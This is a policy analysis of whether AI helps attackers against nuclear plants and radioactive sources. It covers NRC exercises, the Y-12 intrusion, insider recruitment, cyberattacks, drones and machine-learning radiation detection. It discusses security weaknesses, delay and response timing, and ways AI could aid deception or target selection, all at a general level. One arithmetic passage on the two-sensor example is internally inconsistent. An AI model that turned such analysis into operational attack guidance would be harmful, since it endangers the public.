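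Other inspection figures are harder to interpret. Inspectors recorded 64 security findings in 2025, 48 percent fewer than in 2024, although they carried out only 10 percent fewer inspections. The NRC attributes the drop partly to fewer problems in several areas and partly to its own shift towards inspections that focus on the greatest risks. From June 2025, inspectors generally checked only the minimum number of items that their procedures required, so some of the drop may reflect less checking. The NRC also rated all eight ineffective exercises as findings of very low security significance, which is surprising because these exercises are the most realistic test that a site faces.

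In April 2026 the commissioners decided to end this form of testing. After 2028, each plant will conduct its own exercise while the NRC observes, and the security inspection programme will use about half its previous resources. The NRC (2026) argues that the new process makes better use of the plants' own staff and says it will keep the power to review and approve scenarios. That power matters because, if operators propose the attacks they defend against, they have a reason to avoid the scenario they are most likely to lose, and later results will be weaker evidence that sites can withstand an informed attacker.

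### How neglect defeated the barriers at Y-12

The NRC's exercises don't cover government weapons sites, where the best-known security failure occurred. In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the US government stores highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the outside of the storage building but didn't get inside or near the uranium.

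The Energy Department's inspector general blamed the intrusion on ordinary failures. Contractors had left important security equipment unrepaired, staff had become used to false alarms, and the guards responded badly when the activists broke in. The activists were unarmed, had no help from AI, and used no sophisticated method to get in.

In the two-sensor example, neglecting alarms reduces protection more than an attacker does by avoiding the better sensor. If the people watching the alarms dismiss half of the real ones, whichever sensor sets them off, protection falls from 0.88 to 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.44. The attacker only reduced it to 0.72. A second sensor adds little protection when the same person ignores alarms from both.

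The Y-12 break-in makes the design basis threat less reassuring. The site was supposed to stop a trained and armed force, but three protesters got through its outer layers. They knew much less than the attackers it was designed to stop, so the incident also gives little support to the second premise. The storage building remained between them and the uranium, but they had come to protest and did not try to enter it, so the incident does not show how well that last layer would have held.

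AI could make neglect more dangerous if it helped attackers identify sites where security had lapsed. The specialists at the 2025 workshops thought finding weak targets was one of the tasks AI would help with most. Public records are a poor guide to which sites are weak, at least in the United States, because the NRC withholds the details of security findings. A group relying on those records might choose a site that looked weak but was well protected.

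### More capable groups

Even if every site met its design basis threat, AI might increase the number of groups that reach that level. How far the number could rise depends on what groups lack. Suppose four of 100 violent groups have trained people, weapons and help from an insider, and two of those four also know what to attack. AI that gave this knowledge to all 100 would double the number of fully capable groups, from two to four. The other 96 would still lack the people, the weapons or the insider.

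Doubling the number of very dangerous groups would be serious, even if there are few of them. However, the example probably overstates the effect, because a group with military training and a knowledgeable insider is unlikely to lack information about the site.

AI might help a little with the other requirements, for example by making training materials easier to find. But the attackers described in the rule must be able to carry out a violent plan under fire, and that takes practice together. Practice also gives the police or intelligence services a chance to discover the group before it gets near a site.

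### States that assume a weaker attacker

American rules don't apply elsewhere, and the IAEA's guidance is not binding. According to the IAEA's guide, some states have extensive intelligence services to help assess threats, while others have to rely on general information about crime, unrest and terrorism. Some states use what the guide describes as a less rigorous alternative to the design basis threat. The guide recommends a full design basis threat for Category I material and for facilities where sabotage could have severe consequences, which leaves states more freedom over other material and facilities.

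States also differ in how they turn the threat into rules. Under a prescriptive approach, the state lists the measures that each operator must install. This is simple to run, and the state doesn't have to share sensitive information about threats. But according to the guide, such rules make it easy to check each measure, not to show that the whole system works. A site could have every fence and camera on the list and still be unable to stop someone who understood how they fitted together. The argument that defenders have already allowed for AI is much weaker at such a site.

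Under a performance-based approach, the state sets the result the operator must achieve and lets the operator choose the means. This suits the problem better because the system is judged as a whole, by whether it can defeat the assumed attacker. It also demands more of the regulator and the operator. According to the guide, both need enough expertise to judge the result. It recommends force-on-force exercises at least every two to three years.

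The United States is moving further in this direction. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC). Under the proposal, power plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat, but each plant would work out how many armed responders it needs instead of meeting a fixed minimum. A plant could also rely partly on police or other armed responders from outside the site, or entirely on them if the commissioners approved.

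The timing example shows the risk of relying on outside responders. If help takes 900 seconds to arrive instead of 300, attackers at a site with 480 seconds of delay finish seven minutes before it comes, even if their plan is poor. The site would need almost twice as much delay to hold them until help arrives. Some new reactors may have that much, because their designers can build barriers in from the start. Adding it to an old plant would be far harder.

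Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), thinks the purpose of the proposal is to save reactor owners money. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argues that local police have other priorities and lack the training and resources to replace a plant's own guards. He also objects that the new standard would allow a larger release of radiation than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. UCS does welcome stronger protection against theft for certain reactor fuels that could help someone build a weapon.

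The NRC responds to the general worry in its proposal, which would still require operators to detect, assess, intercept and stop an attack. Existing reactors could meet the new standard by continuing to prevent serious damage to the core and used fuel. The agency expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

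Replacing fixed numbers with a performance standard is reasonable in principle, since the number of guards is a poor measure of whether they would win. But such a standard makes honest testing more important, and the NRC is cutting back on testing at the same time. It would end its own exercises and require each plant guard to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. If this weakened protection against well-informed attackers, AI would be more useful to an attacker even if the models did not improve.

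### Checks on people, and structures that need no guards

Access authorisation screens people before they reach a barrier, to decide who may enter sensitive areas without an escort. According to NEI's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the American nuclear industry's trade association, applicants undergo an FBI criminal history check, a psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests, and reviews of their work, education and credit history. After that, colleagues and supervisors watch for unusual behaviour and report it.

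American nuclear plants restrict access by zone, so people approved to enter one area cannot necessarily enter the others. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes three zones: an outer buffer that the owner controls, a protected area open only to some employees and monitored visitors, and a vital area with further restrictions. The vital area contains the reactor, its safety systems and the control room.

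Under a two-person rule, nobody may carry out certain tasks or enter certain places alone. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would be willing to help an attack. If managers paired people at random, both would be willing in only about one pair in a million. The protection is much weaker if employees can choose their partners, or if one recruits the other, because one partner's willingness is then no longer independent of the other's. AI can explain what the rule is for, but it can't give an attacker a badge or persuade a watchful colleague to leave the room.

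The NRC's June proposal would also relax some of these checks. For example, plants would no longer have to repeat the credit check on existing staff, which the NRC says adds little to updated criminal records and observation at work. The NRC may be right about credit checks, but an outsider's research weakens these defences least, so there is a case for more caution in cutting them than in cutting measures that depend on secrecy.

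A containment structure is the strong, sealed building around a reactor. It holds in radioactive material if the equipment inside fails, and it works without an alarm or a guard. At Three Mile Island, about half of the reactor core melted, but the containment kept in nearly all of the radioactive material.

NEI reports that NRC analysis found the areas holding the reactor and the used fuel would withstand the impact of a large airliner. NEI is an industry body and has an interest in emphasising this. The NRC still required plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to explosions or fire, so it was not relying on the structures alone. A containment also can't prevent the theft of material kept elsewhere.

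The NRC acknowledges that most operating reactors were designed before designers took security into account. For new reactors, its *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities* (2026) suggests, for example, putting the reactor and important safety equipment below ground and planning the site so that guards have a clear view. The best design would be one in which an attacker of the assumed strength could not cause a serious release whatever they destroyed. Even complete knowledge of the plant would not help such an attacker cause one. A developer that proved this without counting on guards, alarms or operators would be exempt from most of the physical protection requirements, so the NRC will have to examine such proofs carefully.

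### What AI can't do for an attacker, and whether robots change that

AI can help choose a target, explain a document and suggest an order of events, but it can't be at the site. Someone has to bring the equipment, get through the barriers while guards are on their way, and face them if they arrive in time. For a theft, someone also has to carry the material out and keep it hidden from a state that is searching for it. An insider has to decide to betray colleagues and then act while they are present.

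Advice can make some of these steps quicker, but most of the delay at a well-protected site comes from the physical work of getting through barriers.

Robots could in principle take over part of that work. They don't tire or fear being shot, and a group that had capable ones might need fewer trained people. The public text of the design basis threat describes individuals, hand-carried equipment and vehicles, but doesn't mention robots. The NRC might therefore have to revise it if robots became cheap and capable enough to replace people in an attack. Small flying drones already raise some of these problems.

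For now, though, a ground robot would create new difficulties for an attacker. The group would have to buy or build the robot, practise with it, bring it to the site undetected and keep it working while the guards tried to disable it. The robot would face the same barriers as a person. If it got through them faster, the site operator could add delay or speed up the response, as in the timing example, although building a barrier may take months.

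Defenders can use robots too, and they have the advantage of knowing the ground. The NRC's 2026 guidance for new plants includes remotely operated weapons, whether human-controlled or autonomous, among the active measures an operator might rely on. Such a weapon is already in place when the alarm sounds, so it could shorten the response time more than any improvement in the guards' route. The operator would have to show that the weapon was reliable and available when needed, and security equipment can easily go unrepaired, as it did at Y-12.

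## Where physical protection is thinner: radioactive sources, insiders, computers and drones

The NRC's mock attacks suggest that even attackers with very good information rarely get past armed guards and layers of barriers. Hospitals protect their radioactive sources much more lightly, and barriers do less to stop employees with badges, hackers in another country, and drones. Better information might therefore help an attacker more in these cases.

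### Radioactive sources

Thousands of hospitals, factories and vehicles contain radioactive sources, but the 2025 workshops on AI and nuclear security left these sources out. Lackner and Kara acknowledge in a footnote that the same concern applies to places that hold high-activity material, but say they wanted a well-defined scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page lists radiological threats among the group's aims, so later work may cover them.

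The IAEA ranks sources by comparing their radioactivity with the amount that could cause severe injury if the source were not under control. It also considers the material's form, the shielding and past accidents. The NRC's *Categories of radiation sources* describes the five resulting categories in plain words:

| Category | Radioactivity, as a multiple of the dangerous amount | Effect of an unshielded source on someone close to it | Typical uses |
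|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour | Irradiators, some cancer treatment machines |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Possibly fatal within hours to days | Industrial radiography, some cancer treatments |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Could cause permanent injury within hours, but unlikely to kill | Fixed industrial gauges, oil-well instruments |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Very unlikely to cause permanent injury | Portable gauges, static eliminators |
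| 5 | Below 0.01 | No permanent injury | Some laboratory instruments |

This ranking is based on direct harm to health. The IAEA left out clean-up costs because they vary from one country to another. That makes the ranking a poor guide to the damage from a dirty bomb, which would be mostly economic and psychological.

GAO has argued with the NRC about this for years. According to the NRC, GAO assumed in a 2019 report that a large dirty bomb could cause up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs, and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. GAO wanted the NRC to consider such harm when deciding how strictly to protect sources, and to require more security for high-risk quantities of Category 3 material. The NRC's commissioners voted not to proceed with a draft rule on Category 3, and by June 2024 nearly all work on the recommendations had stopped (GAO). GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations*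 (July 2026) reported that the NRC had implemented none of the nine priority recommendations it had received in May 2025. The security of radioactive sources was one of three areas GAO singled out for attention.

GAO's figures are for a large bomb, and stricter rules would impose costs on many small firms whose sources are unlikely to kill anyone directly. Even so, GAO has the better argument on what to count, because a rule meant to prevent dirty bombs should consider the main harm they would do.

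### What the records of lost and stolen material show

States voluntarily report lost, stolen and otherwise uncontrolled material to an IAEA database. Nuclear Engineering International gives the totals for 1993 to 2025:

| IAEA's judgement | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Connected, or likely to be connected, with trafficking or malicious use | 359 |
| Intent undetermined | 1,120 |
| Not connected, or unlikely to be connected, with either | 3,147 |
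| Total | 4,626 |

The total includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55 percent of these, or about 400, happened during authorised transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70 percent in the past decade. In more than 59 percent of the transport cases, or roughly 240, nobody has recovered the material. States have reported about 12 transport thefts a year, while Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate of 20 million shipments a year.

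Most of the lost or stolen items were industrial or medical sources. Thieves may take them because the equipment looks valuable or would sell as scrap metal. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that most trafficking is opportunistic, with little planning or technical skill, and that money is a principal motive where investigators could establish one. A few cases in the past decade looked better organised. Seizures of material potentially usable in a weapon have mostly involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994.

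These records are evidence against the premise that ignorance was the main obstacle. People with little technical skill have stolen radioactive sources many times, yet attacks with them are very rare. Few thieves seem to want to carry out an attack, and AI doesn't directly change that. But the records are incomplete. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, and late reports of older cases caused the rise from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025.

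The National Academies report that the Islamic State group (ISIS) had access to a cache of cobalt-60 when it overran the Iraqi city of Mosul. No attack with the material followed, but it is hard to tell whether ignorance was the obstacle. The fighters may not have known what they had, or they may have been afraid of the radiation or had easier ways to kill people.

AI could help someone identify a radioactive source and understand how dangerous it is, but attacks with sources require only modest knowledge. A thief would still have to obtain the source and survive handling it. The most dangerous sources are also hard to move. UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer* describes how the University of Connecticut removed four caesium irradiators with cranes, giant casks, flatbed trucks and police escorts. Smaller sources that travel with work crews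 are easier to steal.

### Replacing the source

Hospitals irradiate some blood before transfusion so that the donated cells don't attack the patient's body. Many have used machines containing caesium-137, which a thief could use in a dirty bomb, as the American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026) explains. An X-ray machine can do the same job without radioactive material.

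Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so a hospital with a machine that contains it may have to guard the machine for decades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the source in any year, and that better alarms cut this to 1 in 5,000. Over 30 years, the chance of a theft falls from about 3 percent to 0.6 percent. If AI, a dishonest employee or a broken alarm then makes theft four times as likely, the 30-year chance rises to about 2.4 percent. If the hospital has replaced the source with an X-ray machine, there is no source to steal, whatever a thief knows.

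Removal creates some risk elsewhere, because someone has to transport the source to a disposal site and guard it there. But one escorted trip is much less risky than decades in a building that patients and visitors enter every day.

The US programme is voluntary. Since 2014 the NNSA has removed unwanted caesium irradiators for free and paid up to half the price of an X-ray replacement. The NNSA's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project* fact sheet values each removal at $500,000 or more. It claims the alternatives perform as well or better, but advises hospitals to compare reliability, maintenance and running costs. A hospital may reasonably hesitate if the replacement is likely to need more repairs.

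By July 2025 the programme had eliminated 373 blood irradiators and 273 research irradiators, according to Hirsch (2025), who directs the NNSA's radiological security office. It had removed, or signed contracts to remove, 91 percent of the country's blood irradiators but only 61 percent of its research irradiators. If those percentages refer to the original stock, at least 170 research irradiators had no removal contract. The national goal of replacing caesium irradiators by the end of 2027 covers only those used for blood, so the country could meet it and still have most of the remaining machines. In July 2026 North Dakota became the fourteenth state or territory without high-risk quantities of caesium-137 (NNSA (2026)). Hirsch reports that the American programme inspired Switzerland, which removed its last caesium blood irradiators in 2024, and Britain, which has started a similar effort.

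Some owners keep sources they no longer use, which increases the risk that someone will lose or misuse them (GAO). A separate American programme has recovered more than 48,000 unwanted sources since 1997. The NNSA has developed a tracking system with oil-well logging and industrial radiography firms for sources that companies move between work sites. The system reports a theft or loss early and prompts a police search. Most recent thefts happened in transport, so tracking probably deserves as much attention as hospital security.

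### Insiders

The 2014 sabotage of Belgium's Doel 4 reactor shows that an insider may need little help from AI, since the saboteur already had access and presumably knew the equipment. According to the National Academies, the Belgian regulator responded with new requirements for protection against insiders. The saboteur had still not been identified, so the regulator had to write them without knowing the person's motive or whether better vetting would have helped.

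Doel is only one case, but it suggests that a willing insider doesn't lack information. Most outside groups have no insider, so the greater concern is that AI could help them deceive or recruit one. Violent groups have already taken an interest in nuclear staff. Belgian police discovered that people connected to ISIS had secretly monitored a senior nuclear official who worked at sites with enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs.

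Lackner and Kara warn that AI could write convincing messages tailored to particular employees, to obtain sensitive information or to recruit them. It could also produce false data to mislead staff, or help an attacker pose as a trusted supplier. Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, add that AI could produce better counterfeit certificates, but they regard such uses as improvements on what malicious people can already do. *Threats & Risks to the United Kingdom's Civil Nuclear Sector* (Benjamin and Hoff, 2025), written at the request of Britain's nuclear regulator, lists deepfakes among the threats nuclear operators should expect by 2026.

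Deceiving an employee is much easier than recruiting one. An employee who believes a message comes from a manager may send a document without meaning to help an attack, whereas a recruit has to agree to commit a serious crime and then carry it out in front of colleagues. AI probably helps more with deception, because it is already good at imitating people's writing and voices. Lackner and Kara give no example of AI recruiting a nuclear employee.

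Approaching many employees also raises the recruiter's risk of being reported. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one employee in 1,000 would agree to help and one in ten would report the approach. After 20 approaches, the recruiter has a 2 percent chance of at least one agreement and an 88 percent chance of at least one report. After 200, the chance of an agreement rises to 18 percent, but a report is almost certain. With AI, each approach takes less effort, but that doesn't help the recruiter much if security staff hear about the attempt first. AI would help more if it could identify receptive people, who would be more likely to agree and less likely to report the approach.

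If only one employee in 100 reported an approach in this example, the chance of a report from 20 approaches would fall from 88 percent to 18 percent. Operators can raise the reporting rate by making it easy to report and by not punishing people who answered a suspicious message before realising what it was. Lackner and Kara recommend training staff to expect chatbots that try to deceive or recruit them.

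An employee who receives an unusual request can also call the supposed sender on a number already on file, a check that works even against a perfect imitation. If an insider is recruited, the two-person rule and restricted zones limit what that person can do alone. None of these measures requires detecting the use of AI.

### Computers

Lack of skill has been a real obstacle to computer attacks, and the hacking cases that Anthropic published in 2026 suggest that AI can remove much of that obstacle. It is less clear how much physical damage an attacker using AI could do at a nuclear plant.

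Plants normally separate the office network, which handles administration, from the operational network, which runs the reactor and its cooling. An "air gap" means the operational network has no connection to the internet, so an outsider can't simply send it commands. But people and equipment still have to move between the two sides, so the separation is never perfect.

In 2019 hackers got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant. The malicious software was designed to collect information and didn't affect the separate control systems, according to NDTV. US prosecutors charged four Russian officials with hacking into the computers of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, but no sabotage followed, according to the National Academies.

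Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, shows that an air gap does not make physical damage impossible. It got into isolated systems in Iran's uranium enrichment programme and disrupted the machinery. Its target was not a reactor, and most experts attribute it to governments, not to a terrorist group. AI might eventually give smaller groups some of that capability.

The separation is also becoming harder to maintain. Benjamin and Hoff write that operators are replacing old, custom-built equipment with standard components that exchange more data. Staff then need to learn only one type of system, but an attacker who learns it can use the same techniques at many sites. Experts at an October 2025 workshop reached a similar conclusion about internet-connected industrial devices, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026). Some planned small reactors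 may allow remote operation, which would make complete isolation difficult.

Official warnings became more direct in 2026. Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's safety and security coordination office, told NDTV that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants" and that the agency was helping states prevent it. The British government said in its National Risk Register that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and easier for less skilled people to attempt (Pashby, *UK’s nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, 2026).

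The register's scenario for nuclear plants is much milder than a release of radiation. EDF, which runs British nuclear plants, pointed out to Pashby that the disruption comes from stopping normal operations while investigators confirm that safety and security systems are unaffected, not directly from the attack. EDF has an interest in reassuring the public, but it was quoting the government's assessment.

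In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (Milmo, *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure*, 2026). Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. The forecast covers hospitals and airports as well as power stations, so it could come true without affecting any nuclear plant. However, Benjamin and Hoff considered ransomware the most likely cause of disruption in British civil nuclear power.

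Without anyone entering the site, a cyberattack could interrupt electricity generation, cost the operator a great deal of money and frighten the public. It could also steal confidential documents. This theft may be the most important link between AI and physical attacks, because it could give attackers security information that regulators leave out of public records. Lackner and Kara warn that a cyberattack could also support a physical attack by interfering with security systems.

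A cyberattack alone can't get a group the material for an improvised nuclear device, because someone still has to physically remove the material from storage. Using one to cause a serious radioactive release from a reactor would be very hard. The attacker would have to disrupt the plant, disable its safety systems and keep operators from intervening manually, and the containment structure would still be in place. A reactor that relies more heavily on software for these protections would give an attacker more ways to interfere with them.

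Some defences have to keep up with AI. Participants at a June 2026 VCDNP workshop, *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI*, worried that regulators were falling behind AI developers and that nuclear security staff were falling behind their adversaries. Mechanical safety valves and offline backups don't have to keep up in this way. A valve works the same way however good the attacker's software is, and backups let an operator recover from ransomware without paying, provided that staff have practised restoring them.

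### Drones

Between February 2024 and March 2026, American nuclear operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near 28 sites in 17 states. The NRC released the records in October 2026 after a freedom of information request, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *NRC Records*. None of the records identifies who was flying the drones. Every entry is marked "Closed Unresolved", although nearly all also list an internal NRC review as still open.

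Of the 67 reports, 33 came from less than eight weeks between early December 2024 and late January 2025. That is more than four a week, compared with about one every three weeks in the rest of the period. A coordinated campaign could explain the cluster, but so could greater alertness. Americans were reporting drones all over the country that December, and guards who expect to see drones are likely to report more lights in the sky. Most of the sightings were after dark, when a distant aircraft is easy to mistake for a drone. An airfield's radar did confirm at least one of the drones.

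The records don't show whether the drones belonged to hobbyists, criminals or a foreign state, or whether any were gathering information for an attack. They also contain no evidence that AI was involved. The American sightings are evidence that drones can get close to nuclear sites, but ordinary remote-controlled drones can do that without AI. In future, AI could reduce the skill needed to fly a drone or let one person direct several.

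A drone that gets close can't necessarily cause a release. Guards at one site described drones about a metre across. Such drones have a tiny fraction of the weight and fuel of a large airliner, which the reactor and used-fuel areas would withstand, according to NEI. That is reassuring about the strongest structures, but it doesn't cover everything else on a site. A drone also can't remove material from a locked vault.

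American rules don't require guards at nuclear plants to stop drones by force. The NRC's revised design basis threat left out attacks from the air, and guards have no authority to shoot drones down. Since 2023 operators have had to report suspicious flights within four hours to the local police, the FBI, the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Moltzen, some entries show that a site couldn't reach the aviation agency or didn't contact the FBI.

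Strong structures help protect a plant no matter who is flying the drone or whether AI guides it. The gap in authority to stop drones is a separate problem. If Congress wants drones stopped before they reach a plant, it has to decide who may stop them and who is responsible if the wreckage or a missed shot hits something else.

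## What defensive AI can and cannot offset

Defence requires detection as well as physical measures. The last premise in the argument that AI favours attackers is that defence rests on physical measures, which AI improves less. That is clearly true of walls and locks, but AI ought to help with detection, which means gathering and interpreting information. Researchers have measured this best for the radiation detectors that border officials and police use to look for stolen or smuggled material.

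### How a detector recognises a source

Many radioactive materials give off gamma rays, a penetrating radiation similar to X-rays. Each isotope emits them at characteristic energies. A detector measures the energy of every gamma ray it absorbs, and software counts how many fall into each energy range. The resulting chart, called a gamma-ray spectrum, has peaks that identify the isotope.

The detector also registers natural radiation from soil, building materials and space. This background varies from street to street, and it rises when rain brings down radioactive products of radon, a natural gas. Jones, Bandstra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that software that has not learned how rain changes the background may raise false alarms for hours after the rain stops.

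Other alarms are innocent, meaning the detector correctly found radiation from a harmless source. Hoteling, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia*, measured how often this happens. They collected data from 19 sensors on traffic signals for about 15 months. After they removed instrument faults, 48,974 unusual readings remained, or nearly seven per sensor per day. Most matched medical isotopes, which patients carry in their bodies after a scan or treatment.

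Nobody could examine so many readings by hand for long. Two analysts reviewed 7,967 from the first month, and the team used the 3,555 clearest cases to train software that labelled the rest. It identified about two-thirds of them with more than 95 percent confidence. To test the software, the team drove known sources past the sensors. It generally did well, but it mislabelled every reading from one type of source missing from its training data, usually as rain. The sensors had still flagged these readings as unusual, so an analyst could have caught the mistake. But stolen material is rare, and software trained only on ordinary traffic may have had no similar examples to learn from.

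### What machine learning adds

The established method that Jones and colleagues set out to improve works by comparison with templates. From past readings, the software learns a few basic spectra that it can add together in different proportions to reproduce the background. It then tries to reproduce each new reading twice, once from the background alone and once with the spectrum of a known source added. The alarm score is

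score = 2 × (L₀ − L₁)

where L₀ measures how badly the background alone fits the reading, and L₁ how badly the background plus the source fits it. A high score means that adding the source explains the reading much better. The software repeats this for every source in its library, raises an alarm if the highest score passes a threshold, and names the source that produced it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more sources.

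Jones and colleagues changed the software so that it keeps relearning the background radiation. They trained the old and new versions on readings from Washington, D.C., and ran them on readings from rural New Mexico. The old version raised many false alarms. The new one did too, until its first update. In field trials, a vehicle carried detectors past four sources, eight times at each of six distances, with every method set to one false alarm an hour. The new version generally detected sources from farther away than the old version or a third method already in use. It was somewhat less sensitive to certain materials, a trade-off the team thought worthwhile in a city search.

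Neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI, have done less well. In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) adapted networks designed for images. They stacked spectra from consecutive moments, as image software stacks the red, green and blue layers of a photograph, so that a network could learn how a source's signal rises and fades as a vehicle carries the detector past. For each stack, the network gave the probabilities of ordinary background and of each of 24 types of source.

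They tested the networks on 300 simulated drives through a city, each about an hour long. The table compares their best network with the template method:

| False alarms allowed | Sources detected by the neural network | Sources detected by the template method |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one an hour | 43% | 42% |
| Fewer than one every four hours | 21% | 33% |
| Fewer than one every eight hours | 16% | 30% |

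The simulation's designers deliberately made the sources hard to find, so that existing methods would miss about half of them. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how many real smugglers a detector would catch. With the loosest limit on false alarms, the network detected slightly more sources than the older method and correctly identified more of them, 30 percent against 26 percent. With the strictest limit, it found about half as many as the older method. Jones and colleagues give one false alarm in eight hours as an example of what search teams need, so the bottom row matters most.

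In a separate benchmark, *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (2025), a statistical method also identified isotopes better than machine learning in all three simulated settings. Machine learning was still a good alternative when measurement conditions were uncertain. The older methods work well because physicists already know what most isotopes' spectra look like, so a network has less to learn. Better networks may well overtake them, but how much networks could gain depends on how much information the detector collects.

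### The limit set by counting

Gamma rays arrive at random. If the background averages 400 counts a second, one second may bring 385 and the next 420. A source stands out only if it adds more than these chance variations. Rofors, Abgrall and colleagues (2024), in *Simulations of Sparse Static Detector Networks for City-Scale Radiological/Nuclear Detection*, use the standard measure:

signal-to-noise ratio = S / √(S + B)

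S is the number of counts from the source and B is the number from the background. Gamma rays spread out as they travel, so doubling the distance to the source cuts S to a quarter. S grows in proportion to the counting time, while the chance variations grow with the square root of that time. For a weak source, the ratio of S to those variations therefore grows only with the square root of the time, so making up for a fourfold loss takes 16 times as long.

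With invented numbers, and a background of 400 counts a second throughout:

| Distance | Source counts per second | Counting time | Total source counts | Total background counts | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 4 seconds | 160 | 1,600 | 3.8 |
| Doubled | 10 | 4 seconds | 40 | 1,600 | 1.0 |
| Doubled | 10 | 64 seconds | 640 | 25,600 | 4.0 |

The last ratio is slightly higher than the first because the source's own counts also vary, and they make up a smaller share of the total at the greater distance.

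A passing vehicle spends less than 64 seconds in front of a detector, and shielding weakens the signal further. Better software can get more information from the gamma rays that reach the detector, for example by analyzing the whole spectrum instead of only the total count, but it can't make up for those that don't. As methods approach this limit, further improvements gain less.

More detectors can collect more gamma rays. Rofors and colleagues simulated 9,000 vehicles driving through a city centre with up to 200 detectors, and combined weak signals from detectors that the same car had passed. Simply adding the readings together also adds a lot of background from times when the car wasn't there. Cameras that recognised the car's colour removed about half of this background, and recognising its make as well helped considerably more. In this case AI does raise the signal-to-noise ratio, by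 identifying which readings to combine.

The arrangement has drawbacks. If ten detectors work separately and the group is to raise no more than one false alarm every eight hours, each detector can raise no more than one every 80 hours, which makes it less sensitive. A network that also reads number plates would work better still, but it would record where everybody drives. The simulation did not include the effect of rain, so a real network would probably do somewhat worse. Rofors and colleagues also point out that a car that passes no detector will not set off an alarm, "no matter how advanced an algorithm" analyses the data.

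### Why most alarms are innocent

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million vehicles pass a detector and one carries a stolen source. The detector has a 95 percent chance of catching it, and 0.1 percent of the other vehicles set off an innocent alarm.

| Case | Innocent alarms | Chance of catching the source | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,000 | 95% | About 1 in 1,050 |
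| Better software recognises harmless causes | 100 | 95% | About 1 in 106 |
| The operator just raises the alarm threshold | 100 | 60% | About 1 in 168 |

If an inspection takes half an hour, the better software saves inspectors 450 of their 500 hours, though it doesn't make them more likely to catch the source. About 99 in 100 alarms are still innocent, so officials can't treat an alarm as proof that they have found the source.

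The bottom row shows how a drop in innocent alarms can mislead. Raising the threshold would also cut innocent alarms tenfold, and a much higher share of the remaining alarms would be real, but the detector would miss the source 40 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Reports of fewer innocent alarms should therefore also state how detection changed.

Real rates of innocent alarms can be far higher than 0.1 percent. In 2013, about 10 percent of the roughly 2,400 trucks a day at one gate in the Spanish port of Valencia set off innocent alarms, according to Fundación Valenciaport. The foundation ran a pilot there with a neural network and reports that the network reduced the number of innocent alarms staff had to process.

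Careful calibration of simpler software had already reduced radiation alarms at American ports years before today's AI models. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2016) describes a four-year project to reduce alarms from harmless cargo, such as tiles and granite, on the monitors that vehicles and containers pass through. The country had about 1,300 of these monitors. Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016) reports that new settings cut alarms by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings. Newer AI therefore has fewer alarms left to remove.

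Inspectors remain necessary because, unlike roadside software, they can stop a vehicle, hold an instrument close to it for several minutes, and compare the cargo with its papers. Measuring up close for longer overcomes the problems of distance and counting time. The IAEA's *Improved Assessment of Initial Alarms from Radiation Detection Instruments* describes a research project to give inspectors a database of materials that cause alarms and software that helps them decide whether an alarm is innocent or suspicious. Fewer innocent alarms may also prevent the kind of complacency among inspectors that false alarms caused at Y-12.

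Detectors at ports and on roads can detect stolen material only after the thief has got past the site's guards, and an alarm then helps only if police can reach the vehicle before it disappears. The National Academies think terrorists with a nuclear device would probably avoid major ports and border crossings for fear of losing control of it. A detector at the site's exit is more useful because guards are close enough to respond in time.

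None of this helps much against sabotage, because a saboteur does not need to move radioactive material. The damage at Doel 4 released no radioactive material, so even a perfect detector outside the plant would have found nothing.

### Cameras and intrusion alarms

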